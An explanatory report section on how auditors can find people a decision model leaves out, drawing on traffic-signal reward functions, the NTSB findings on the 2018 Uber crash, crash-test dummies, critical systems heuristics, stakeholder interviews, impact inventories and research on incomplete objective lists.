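Assumptions about people's bodies can also be hard to find in an ODD description, because a state variable must either differ between entities of the same kind or change over time. Sex, for instance, is a state variable if the model has males and females, but not if it has only females. Similarly, walking speed is a state variable if pedestrians differ in speed, but if they all walk at 1.2 metres per second it is a parameter, and Grimm warns modellers not to list parameters among the state variables. The assumption that everyone has the same body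 may therefore appear only in the details of a submodel, many pages after the table of entities.

ODD can't fairly be faulted for failing at a job it wasn't designed for, but it also has problems as a way to describe models. Grimm and colleagues report that modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind instead of the program they wrote. Their advice is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." A description is typically 5 or 10 pages long, and can exceed 30 for a very complex model, so descriptions often go in a supplement, which reviewers may read less carefully. The share of papers using ODD has grown significantly only in the life sciences. An auditor of a traffic model probably won't have an ODD description, but can use ODD's headings and add the questions about harm, the objective function and bodies.

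### Pedestrians in research on traffic signals

The junction model's objective is common. The engineering consultancy Kittelson (2022) writes that engineers in the United States have traditionally timed signals to minimise vehicle delay, often at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists, and lack tools for calculating the delay to these groups. *Improving Pedestrian Facilities At Signalised Crossings* (Hassan, 2013) also describes systems designed around vehicle capacity and delay, with pedestrians' needs considered separately.

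Studies that consider pedestrians separately have often considered only their safety. Turner, Vallyon and colleagues (2008), in *Reducing Pedestrian Delays at Traffic Signals*, explain that people who get tired of waiting may cross against the signal, endangering themselves and other road users. Much of the literature they reviewed therefore treated pedestrian delay as a problem of compliance and safety, not as part of how long a walk takes. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA (2011), describes the country's past approach similarly. Under such an approach, pedestrians can act and can be injured, but their lost time counts only if it leads them to take risks, so the results leave out the time lost by someone who waits patiently for two minutes at every crossing.

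Counting that time can change which plan is best. Ishaque and Noland (2007), in *Trade-offs between vehicular and pedestrian traffic using micro-simulation methods*, simulated a simple street network with different signal cycles and pedestrian phases. They calculated the cost of delay to vehicles and pedestrians, using various weights for the value of each group's time, and found that the preferred policy may differ from the one chosen for vehicles alone. Because the network was hypothetical, the result shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one would happen on real streets.

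Many recent studies use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. The reward is the objective function, so it determines whose delays the software learns to reduce. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, called the literature on pedestrians at junctions controlled this way scarce. They tested 30 rewards at junctions serving vehicles and pedestrians. Earlier researchers had designed some of these for vehicles only, and the study extended them to pedestrians. Rewards based on the speed of the network gave the lowest waiting times for both groups.

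The wording of a goal does not always show whose interests the reward counts. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) aims to minimise travel time for "all commuters", by which it means both vehicles that can send data to the signals and vehicles that can't. The reward adds up the squared delay of every incoming vehicle, a formula meant to encourage fairness among vehicles only.

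Pedestrians can also enter a traffic model purely as obstacles. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of signal control by reinforcement learning, lists several studies that include pedestrians. One tested a system's performance when jaywalkers slow vehicles down. Another study in the review minimised delay per person instead of per vehicle, which would account for the passengers on the crowded bus but would not by itself include anyone on foot.

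Some newer studies count pedestrians directly. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) bases its reward on the number of people delayed, including bus passengers, people in cars and pedestrians. People in a vehicle count as delayed when it moves slower than 5 km/h, and pedestrians count while they wait in a designated crossing zone. This corrects the two main omissions in the junction model. However, the reward leaves out pedestrians who wait to cross elsewhere, and at the kerb it counts someone who needs 15 seconds to cross the same as someone who needs 10.

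Including pedestrians doesn't have to make drivers worse off. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a learned system with conventional signal timings in simulation. With demand doubled, the average wait fell from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles and from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians. But the comparison used only one set of existing timings, so it provides little evidence about the choice a city faces once its signals work as well as they can.

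Including pedestrians doesn't guarantee that they benefit much, either. *DeCoR* (2026) reports an experiment with three rewards that all count both pedestrian and vehicle waits. Replacing the basic reward with one that increases linearly cut total waiting time by 50.3% for vehicles but only 5.9% for pedestrians, and the longest pedestrian wait hardly changed. Using one that increases exponentially instead cut total waiting time by 54.6% for vehicles and 15.1% for pedestrians, and the longest pedestrian wait by 17.8%. So when the auditor writes "yes" in the column for the objective function, it is worth adding how the harm enters the function.

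These examples show that researchers now often have the means to count pedestrians, and that several do. They don't establish what share of recent studies leave pedestrians out, because they are not a survey.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

How a model treats a person can also depend on where that person is. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car's decision model classified the objects around the car, predicted their paths and adjusted the car's route to avoid them.

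The vehicle's automated driving software predicted an object's path from the object's past movements and a "goal" that the software assigned to it. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane. A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk got no explicit goal, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

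The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it had no record of her movement from which to predict her path. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and at other moments it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

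The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had introduced to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gives this as the reason the software neither classified the pedestrian correctly nor predicted her path. The final report separates the two failures. The software could identify pedestrians in general but failed to identify her, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking. A better classifier alone would not have fixed the second failure. An audit inventory with separate rows for pedestrians near crosswalks and pedestrians elsewhere would have revealed it, because the second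 row would have had no goal listed.

Uber had the information. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their human operators had occasionally seen pedestrians cross between junctions, and operator training covered jaywalkers. The company expected the operator in the driver's seat to handle what the software could not. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

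Uber later changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk and would keep an object's past positions when its label changed. The company reran the sensor data from the crash through a version with these and other changes, and reported that the car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because it tested many changes at once, the result can't show how much difference the missing goal made.

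### Crash-test dummies

A crash test uses a physical dummy to represent a person. The dummy can't act, but it can be harmed, and the forces its sensors measure count directly towards the car's result. It does well on the inventory except on the question of whose bodies it represents.

The standard adult dummy in US frontal crash tests represents a man of about 5 feet 9 inches and 171 pounds. Regulators also use a female dummy of about 4 feet 11 inches and 108 pounds, which represents a woman smaller than about 95% of American women. In the government's frontal test for safety ratings, it sits in the passenger seat. Its designers largely scaled it down from the male dummy, and scaling does not reproduce the shape of a woman's pelvis or the strength of her neck.

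A car could therefore do well in the test and still protect women badly. Injury statistics alone can't show how often that happens. If women are hurt more often than men, the dummies could be the cause, but the two groups might also drive different cars or have different kinds of crashes. A fair comparison would have to match the cars and the crashes.

In November 2025, the US Department of Transportation presented the design of a new female dummy, the THOR-05F, based on women's anatomy and equipped with many more sensors. Using it in the official tests required a further rule. It also represents a very small woman, so even if it were adopted, the tests would still lack a dummy representing a woman of average size.

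## Listing the affected parties without the model

The junction model's inventory lists vehicles, the people in them, pedestrians and signals. An auditor who looks for anyone missing from that list will probably think of cyclists, because they resemble the entries already there. The auditor is less likely to think of a woman whose bedroom window is ten metres from the stop line, because the list covers road users and she isn't one. So the auditor needs a second list, based on the decision instead of the model, and should finish it before looking at the model again.

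A model's categories influence the search for affected parties partly because they provide the vocabulary. The word "delay", for example, suggests people who are trying to get somewhere. The available data also influence the search. Sanders, Neumann and Basu (2016), in *Recommendations of the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine*, advise analysts to decide what a model should represent separately from looking for data, so that the available data don't determine the choice.

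By this stage the auditor has read the model and can't forget it, so restating the decision without the model's terms helps. "Minimise vehicle delay" becomes "change how long the lights stay red and green at this junction, day and night, for several years". It helps more to give that sentence to a colleague who has never seen the model and ask them to list the affected parties.

The second list will also have gaps. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, argue that any description of a situation is a selective map, so nobody can check a model against the situation itself. But the differences between two maps can expose the judgements behind both. An incomplete second list is therefore still useful, as long as its gaps differ from the model's.

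### Twelve questions about where the boundary lies

Critical systems heuristics is a set of twelve questions, in four groups, that the social scientist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s. The questions are meant to bring out boundary judgements, which are often unstated decisions about which facts and whose interests belong to a problem. The table lists the questions in short form, with answers for the city's present approach to its signals.

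| Group | Question | Answer for the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | Drivers |
| | What is the purpose? | To keep traffic moving |
| | What counts as an improvement? | Fewer vehicle-hours of delay |
| Control | Who decides? | The city's traffic department |
| | What does the decision-maker control? | The signal timings |
| | What lies outside the decision-maker's control? | Bus timetables and drivers' choice of route |
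| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | Traffic engineers |
| | What counts as relevant knowledge? | Vehicle counts and simulations |
| | What is supposed to guarantee success? | Agreement between simulated and measured delays |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Nobody |
| | How can those people challenge the plan? | By complaining after the change |
| | How does the city reconcile different views of what an improvement is? | It considers only one |

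The auditor asks each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. For the signals, the beneficiaries ought to include everyone who has to cross the road, and the experts might include the warden who helps children across every morning. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that groups answer the "ought" questions first, because people find them easier and the answers make their values clear before they describe the present situation. Each difference between an "is" and an "ought" answer points to a party or concern that somebody has left out.

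The first nine questions are about people involved in the decision, and the last three are about people who are affected but have no part in it. Ulrich calls the person who speaks for this second group the witness. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* describes Ulrich's witness as also arguing for those who can't speak for themselves, including future generations and non-human nature. At the junction, an organisation for older people could be the witness for slow walkers, and a school the witness for its pupils.

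Martin Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three projects in Botswana in the 1990s. The government and its foreign donors were trying out participatory planning, which was meant to rely less on large surveys and more on what rural people knew and wanted. Reynolds first wrote down his own "ought" answers, which were that the beneficiaries should be the rural poor, future generations and nature, and that the people who shared the communal land should make the decisions. He then did fieldwork and talked to 78 stakeholders across the projects. In practice, government departments were the immediate beneficiaries, donor agencies controlled the resources, consultants supplied the expertise, and non-governmental organisations acted as the witness for poor people, future generations and nature.

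Comparing the two sets of answers raised doubts about how the projects measured success. One project measured it mainly by how many people took part and how many self-help schemes they started. Local government officers gained most directly, by learning to run participatory meetings. Reynolds asked whether poor people would have gained more from better access to land and control over it, since much evidence linked rural poverty to the fencing of communal land. A project could have scored well on participation even if poor people were losing their grazing land.

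The evaluation had a similar weakness. Reynolds chose the ideal answers himself and, for the beneficiaries' side, interviewed government departments that claimed to work on behalf of the rural poor. He assumed that these departments would represent the poor properly, or that non-governmental organisations would if the departments failed to. He recorded this assumption openly, but a witness can be mistaken about what other people need or have different interests from theirs.

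The twelve questions are good for finding parties who are left out because of who holds power or whose knowledge counts, but less useful for working out a decision's physical effects. Someone who has never thought about exhaust fumes could answer all twelve and still miss the woman at the window. Ulrich warns that no method can determine the right boundary, and that the questions only bring people's assumptions into the open for debate.

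The wording can also be an obstacle. A student who had used the questions in interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that a short version is enough for most people. In a project with the Makushi people of Guyana, Ulrich, Reynolds and their colleagues had to reword the questions as short phrases for a community more used to speech and pictures than to written text.

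Ulrich and Reynolds define the witness as someone who represents people negatively affected, which can also leave out people who only miss a benefit. If the junction already runs on plan L and the city keeps it, pedestrians are no worse off than before, but under plan S their longest wait would be a minute shorter. The auditor should therefore ask who would gain or lose under every option, including those the model does not select.

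### Following the effects of each option

Effect tracing starts with what an option changes in the world and follows the change outwards, one link at a time. At each link, the auditor asks whose body or livelihood is there. A list of channels helps to keep the search from stopping at the first effect that comes to mind. Eight useful ones are place, air, noise, injury, time, unpaid care, price and data. For the signals, the results might look like this:

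| Channel | What could differ between the plans | Who is there |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where queues reach, and whether drivers switch to side streets | Residents who can't get out of their drives, and drivers already using the side streets |
| Air | How many engines run beside the pavement | Residents and people waiting to cross |
| Noise | How often traffic stops and pulls away | Residents, especially at night |
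| Injury | How many people cross against the signal | Pedestrians, and the cyclists and drivers who might hit them |
| Time | Waits at the kerb and in the queue | Pedestrians, drivers, and bus passengers on board and at later stops |
| Unpaid care | Whether a child or a frail person can cross alone | The parent or neighbour who has to go with them |
| Price | How long deliveries take, and whether customers bother to cross | Shopkeepers and delivery drivers |
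| Data | Nothing, if both plans use the same detectors | Nobody |

The empty last row is worth keeping because it shows that the auditor considered the channel and found no difference.

A small effect can lead to larger ones. Suppose a cleaner on her way to a bus stop across the junction arrives just as the crossing phase ends. Under plan L she waits 110 seconds and misses her bus. The next one comes 20 minutes later, so she is late for her shift and her employer docks her pay. The colleague she was due to replace has to stay on, and that colleague's child waits at the school gate. Under plan S she would have waited 50 seconds and might have caught the bus. Most crossings won't have consequences like these, but this example adds the employer, the colleague and the child to the list, even though they may never go near the junction.

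A chain of effects could go on forever, so the auditor needs a rule for stopping. It is reasonable to stop when the effect would be the same under every option, or when several further links add nobody new to the list. The auditor should also mark which entries are well established and which are guesses, but doesn't have to estimate the size of any effect yet.

Health economists have a related problem with treatments that affect people other than the patient. *A comprehensive framework for considering additional unintended consequences in economic evaluation* notes that guidelines generally tell analysts to consider all relevant direct and indirect effects, but that these are often limited to effects on health. *On spillovers in economic evaluations* shows that a patient's illness may distress a relative enough to make them work less well, and that caring for the patient may harm the relative's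 employment long after the caring has ended. Bereavement may have a similar effect. Analysts often count the patient's lost work, though not consistently, but they have given much less attention to the work that other people lose.

Tracing works well for physical effects and can find people who have no connection with the decision-maker, but it depends heavily on what the auditor knows. An auditor who has never walked with a blind person may not realise that traffic noise can help blind people judge when to cross, and that changing the signals' rhythm could therefore confuse them. Tracing is also less useful than the questions about legitimacy for finding people who lose a say in the decision but suffer no other harm.

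### Asking people who else is affected

The people who use or live near a junction know things that the auditor doesn't, and two techniques help the auditor choose whom to interview. In stratified selection, the auditor divides the population into kinds of people and picks some from each, which keeps the search from staying within one social circle. In snowball selection, the auditor asks each interviewee to name others who are affected and then interviews them too. This can help the auditor find kinds of people they hadn't thought of.

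Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, combined the two in planning a carbon-free energy supply for a university campus in Bochum, Germany. They already had an optimisation model for finding the cheapest mix of heat pumps, boilers and other equipment. Before using it to generate options, they listed people and groups that might be relevant, then checked and extended the list while interviewing 16 people, including university managers, building staff, students, employees, energy suppliers, a climate group and the state agency that owns the buildings.

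The interviewers asked people what mattered to them, not which equipment they preferred. They let people brainstorm and prompted them with a list of objectives from earlier research. Bergup and colleagues used the answers to draw up 11 measures of how good an energy supply would be. Only two, investment costs and running costs, came directly from the model. The other nine needed separate calculations. They included the number of staff needed to run the equipment, the space it would take up on campus and the number of truck deliveries a year. A model that only minimises cost could recommend a wood-pellet boiler without accounting for the trucks that deliver the pellets.

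Bergup and colleagues then used these measures to steer the model towards more varied options, and generated 691. For some concerns, including the space taken up on campus, this gave a wider range than varying one technology at a time. So the interviews affected which options people could choose from, as well as how they judged them. Finding a concern doesn't settle how much weight it should have, and most interviewees later gave the quality of life on campus the lowest priority of the five main objectives.

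This kind of search can still miss affected parties. In the example, none of the groups interviewed consists of people who live along the trucks' route or where the wood is cut, although one of the 11 measures covers the environmental impact of land use. Participants can also drop out. No energy supplier was among the 12 people who took part in the second round, when Bergup and colleagues asked how important each objective was. The main reason was lack of time.

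For the traffic signals, the auditor could begin with people who walk, cycle, drive or take the bus through the junction, and those who live or work beside it. Interviews at different hours will reach different people, such as night-shift workers and schoolchildren. Each interview can end by asking who else would notice if the lights worked differently, and who would disagree with what the interviewee has said. A bus driver might mention the passengers at later stops, and a resident might mention the side street that drivers use when the queue is long.

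It is better to ask open questions before showing people a list of prompts, because the prompts can steer them just as the model's variables steer the auditor. Even then, interviews tend to miss isolated people, whom nobody names, and people without the time or confidence to talk. People who have already given up are also hard to find. A man who stopped crossing at the junction two years ago because he couldn't get across in time won't be there when the interviewer comes, but his doctor or the local day centre may know about him. Infants, animals and people not yet born need someone else to describe how the decision would affect them.

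### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design, an approach to technology, in the 1990s. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with it. If a hospital introduces electronic records, the doctors and nurses who use them are direct stakeholders, and a patient who never sees the screen is an indirect one.

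Friedman and her colleagues applied this to offices where a large screen showed live video of a public plaza outside. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people walking across the plaza were indirect stakeholders. A study of only the office workers could have shown whether the screen made a windowless room more pleasant, but not what the people in the plaza thought about appearing on it.

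Distinguishing direct from indirect stakeholders is quick, and it corrects the common habit of considering only "users". At the junction, drivers and pedestrians are direct stakeholders because they respond to the signals. Residents and passengers waiting at later stops are indirect stakeholders. A person can be both, such as a resident who drives to work, and the auditor should then list both roles because their interests may conflict.

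The "indirect" class is very large, and the definition gives no method for finding its members, so an auditor still has to trace effects or ask people. The two classes also don't reflect importance, since a pedestrian who presses a button once a year counts as a direct stakeholder and the woman who sleeps beside the junction every night counts as an indirect one.

In a human-rights impact assessment, the assessor goes through a list of rights and asks who could lose each one. For the signals, the assessor might think of the man who no longer crosses when considering freedom of movement, and of disabled people in general when considering the right not to suffer discrimination. Starting from rights helps to find serious harms to small groups, but it may miss minor harms to many people, such as a longer wait for everyone on foot.

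In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, a proposal to the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) make the search for stakeholders part of assessing an AI system's impact. While planning the project, the team developing the system identifies relevant stakeholders and the rights at risk. It later analyses the stakeholders in more detail, considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice, and decides what it wants from engaging with people and how to do it. It then revisits its earlier work. During the impact assessment, stakeholders help judge the harms already listed and can add new ones.

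Under the proposal, the amount of engagement depends on a preliminary estimate of risk. This saves effort on harmless projects, but a team that overlooks a group at the start may judge the risk to be low and plan little engagement, which leaves that group fewer chances to come forward. Repeating the assessment during the project, as the proposal provides, reduces this danger. A cautious auditor would also do a few interviews before estimating the risk.

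When the model is a war game or scenario exercise, the auditor can identify more affected parties with the critical scenario method, which examines the interests behind imagined futures. For most decision models, the auditor will do best to combine at least two methods that fail in different ways, such as tracing and interviews, before reopening the model.

### Matching the two lists

The auditor can now compare the independent list with the model's inventory in a gap table. Each row covers one party on the list and shows how the decision could affect that party, what the model contains and what is missing. The model can use a different name for a party, but it has to include the same effects. The junction model includes a bus, for example, but may leave out the passengers' lost time.

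| Party on the independent list | Possible effect | What the model contains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers alone in a car | Delay at the junction | Delay to each vehicle | None for this effect |
| Bus passengers on board | Delay at the junction | One vehicle per bus | Merged |
| Bus passengers at later stops | A late bus | Nothing | Absent |
| Pedestrians in general | A long wait to cross | A crossing phase, but no waiting time | Uncounted |
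| Slow walkers | A long wait, and too little time to cross | A crossing phase that implies one walking speed | Uncounted and disembodied |
| Residents beside the junction | Noise and exhaust fumes | Nothing | Absent |
| Drivers who might change route | A different journey | The same 1,200 vehicles under both plans | Unresponsive |
| Drivers and residents on the diverted route | More traffic | Nothing | Absent |

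Half of the rows describe people whom the model includes but represents inadequately. An auditor who looked only for absent parties would have missed them. Drivers take up three rows because the model represents some of them adequately and others inadequately, which a single row would have hidden.

The gaps don't all count against the model's recommendation. Plan L causes 10 vehicle-hours of delay per hour, so on average 10 vehicles are waiting at any moment, compared with 12 under plan S. Residents may therefore have fewer engines idling beside their windows under plan L. But slow walkers waiting at the kerb would probably prefer plan S.

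The auditor should also check the model for parties missing from the independent list, because each one is a gap in that list. Suppose the signal software had a rule that gives priority to ambulances, and neither the tracing nor the interviews had identified ambulance patients. The auditor would add the patients and look for other people the same methods might have missed. A full table does not prove that it includes everyone affected.

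Health economists have an established form of gap table called an impact inventory. *Recommendations for Conduct, Methodological Practices, and Reporting of Cost-effectiveness Analyses* (Sanders, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) calls for every analysis to report its results from two perspectives. The health care perspective includes effects on health and medical costs, whether insurers or patients pay them. The societal perspective adds other effects. If a hospital sends patients home two days earlier, its savings count from both perspectives, but a relative's unpaid nursing and the extra trips to a clinic count only from the societal one.

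The rows of the inventory list effects, grouped by sector. One group covers health outcomes and medical costs, another covers patients' time, unpaid carers' time and transport, and the rest cover areas such as work, education, crime, housing and the environment. Two columns, one for each perspective, show whether the analysis includes each effect, and a final column gives the source of the evidence. Sanders and colleagues want analysts to consider the inventory while designing a study and to publish it even if the study covers only health care.

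Analysts may exclude an effect that is too small to matter, but it stays in the inventory. In the panel's full recommendations, Sanders and colleagues say that the table should indicate the effect's size to make clear why the analysts excluded it. The same rule would improve the gap table for the signals. If the city decides that the extra noise is negligible, the residents should keep their row, with a note of who measured the noise and when. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the city considered the residents or forgot them.

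Such a table is needed because an analysis can be narrower than its label suggests. Sanders and colleagues cite a review of 1,163 studies published up to 2005, in which only 341, or 29%, took a societal perspective. Studies that claimed to do so often left out patients' and carers' time, transport, or costs in other sectors such as education. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* found that the problem had persisted. Authors often misstated their perspective or didn't state it clearly, and studies called societal seldom counted much beyond work and transport. According to *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families*, counting the effects on families sometimes changes whether a treatment seems worth its cost. The 1974–2018 review recommends consistent use of the inventory to reduce these problems, but it doesn't measure whether this works.

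However, an impact inventory lists effects, whereas a gap table lists parties. The inventory can therefore merge patients whose journeys get shorter with patients whose journeys get longer, because both belong in the row for transport costs. The panel partly addresses this by recommending that analysts include every affected group, such as both mother and child when a treatment affects both, and report differences between subgroups. An auditor can go further and give each group its own row.

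The printed template can also influence what the auditor looks for, just as a model does. It has no row for noise, and its example of an environmental effect is toxic waste. Its row for "other" effects helps only someone who has already thought of one. The auditor should therefore start with a blank page, then use the template to check for anything missing.

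## Judging how complete the list is

The independent list for the junction may also have gaps, and nobody has a complete list to check it against. The auditor can still learn how much people tend to forget, use the prompts that worked best in experiments, and estimate how many parties are missing by comparing lists that people made separately.

### How much people forget

Some of the best measurements come from research on personal decisions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school and to list all their objectives, meaning everything they wanted from the choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, such as a good location or a wide range of electives, and ticked the ones that mattered to them. They then matched the ticked objectives to their own lists. If a ticked objective had no match, the student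 cared about it but hadn't thought of it.

On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly had thought of 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6. They had missed about four of the ten objectives they ranked as most important. About 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed their most important one.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. If some students had stopped early, those who thought of the fewest objectives should have recognised the most new ones afterwards, but there was no such pattern. In another of the experiments, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance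 and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

The ratings make it less likely that students ticked objectives they didn't really have just because they saw them on the master list. The researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. Generous matching caused an error in the opposite direction. One student counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts, which made that student's original list look more complete than it was.

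The same paper describes interviews that Keeney held in the 1990s with 12 executives of Seagate Software, a new company that its parent had put together from about a dozen smaller ones. He asked each executive for the company's objectives, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and later sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named only 14 of them, or 36%.

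All 12 Seagate executives named an objective for the software business itself, 9 named one for employees' satisfaction, 7 for shareholders and 6 for customers. Only one named an objective for society, although society was among the interviewer's categories. These results come from a single company, and the other 11 executives may have thought that society's interests weren't the company's concern. But if an auditor had asked any one of them who mattered, the answer would probably have left out most people outside the company.

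### Which prompts help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had left objectives out of their own lists for buying a poster. Of those who gave a usable answer, about 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough, and 49% said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the decision.

The researchers also sorted the objectives from their earlier experiments into four categories. In the business school experiment, students thought of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If they had missed objectives at random, those figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. So people seem to miss objectives in clusters. The analysis probably exaggerates the clustering, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had thought of, and some categories would rank higher by luck.

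The paper then compared ways of asking people for more objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then each received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more if they try.

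| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 |

Only a fifth of the students who were simply asked to review their lists added anything. The warning made a large difference, but adding the category names didn't reliably increase its effect. Students given a higher target found more objectives, though those asked for nine found fewer than five on average. Across all the prompts, students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones.

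Category names also had mixed results when students saw them from the start. In an experiment with 158 students choosing a business school, those who received category names listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for those with a blank page. But students in both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed, so the names seem to have made the lists more detailed without making them more complete. Students who saw four sample objectives at the top of the page did worse, missing 10.8 on average, perhaps because the samples kept their attention on similar objectives.

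The plain request hardly worked, and an auditor who asks a colleague "Have I missed anyone?" is making the same request. The auditor would do better to explain that first lists often miss half of what matters and ask for a specific number of additions. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the original list. The auditor shouldn't put examples such as "drivers, cyclists, pedestrians" at the top of the colleague's page. A high target may produce some far-fetched parties, so the auditor should check that the decision could affect each one.

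### Why gaps are hard to notice

People are also poor at noticing what is missing from a list someone else has made. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. Some people saw the full tree, which had six branches for specific kinds of problem, including battery, fuel and ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the six specific branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each branch they could see.

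*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. People who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other". They put only about twice the original 7.8% there, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as everyone else.

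Later researchers disagreed about the cause. The original explanation was availability. People judge something as more common if it comes to mind easily, so they underestimate "other" because they can't easily think of what belongs there. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was that people might put a cause under a different branch from the one the designer intended (ambiguity). The other was that people might assume a serious diagram would include all the main causes (credibility). Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity could add to it, but that credibility caused none of the underestimation.

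Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that these explanations were not enough. They proposed that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share and then adjust too little. In the full tree, "other" and the three branches missing from the shortened tree are four of the seven categories, so together they would start with 57%. In the shortened tree, "other" is one of four categories and would start with only 25%, so its share would be too small even if people remembered every missing cause.

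Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people with more knowledge were less biased by a shortened tree but didn't correct fully for what was missing.

The remedy depends on which explanation applies. If the problem is availability, the auditor needs to bring the missing parties to mind, for example by interviewing people who live near the junction. If people divide their attention equally among the rows they see, the auditor needs to split up the row for "others". In a table with rows for drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians and "other affected people", readers may treat the last row as a small remainder, even if it stands for ten different groups. Either way, an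 experienced traffic engineer's feeling that the list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

All these experiments are about objectives or causes rather than the people a decision would affect, so their percentages don't transfer directly to a list of parties. People might do worse at listing parties, because other people's interests are easier to forget than one's own. They might also do better, because some affected people can be seen on a walk around the junction, whereas objectives can't be seen. The experiments give good reason to distrust a first list, but the auditor can't use them to estimate what share of the parties it contains.

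### Lists of stakeholders

Software engineers have studied lists of people more directly. In *StakeNet*, Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010) developed a form of snowball selection in which stakeholders recommend other stakeholders and give their roles. The recommendations form a network, and the project team uses measures of each person's position in it to help decide whom to listen to most. They tested the method on a project at University College London to replace the systems for building access, library use and identity cards, which had about 30,000 users.

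In a study using data from 68 stakeholders, the method had high recall, meaning that it found a large share of the people on a reference list. It also identified an important role that the project team had overlooked, an omission that had significantly affected the project. This is better evidence for auditors than the experiments with students, because the people on the list had a stake in a real decision and leaving someone out had consequences.

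This is still only one project, inside an organisation whose members mostly know who does what. A person who lives beside a junction may not know the night-shift cleaner who crosses it at five in the morning. Recall also depends on the reference list, so if that list lacks a group, missing the same group does not lower a search's recall. A person's position in a network of recommendations may show how well known or influential they are rather than how much they have to lose.

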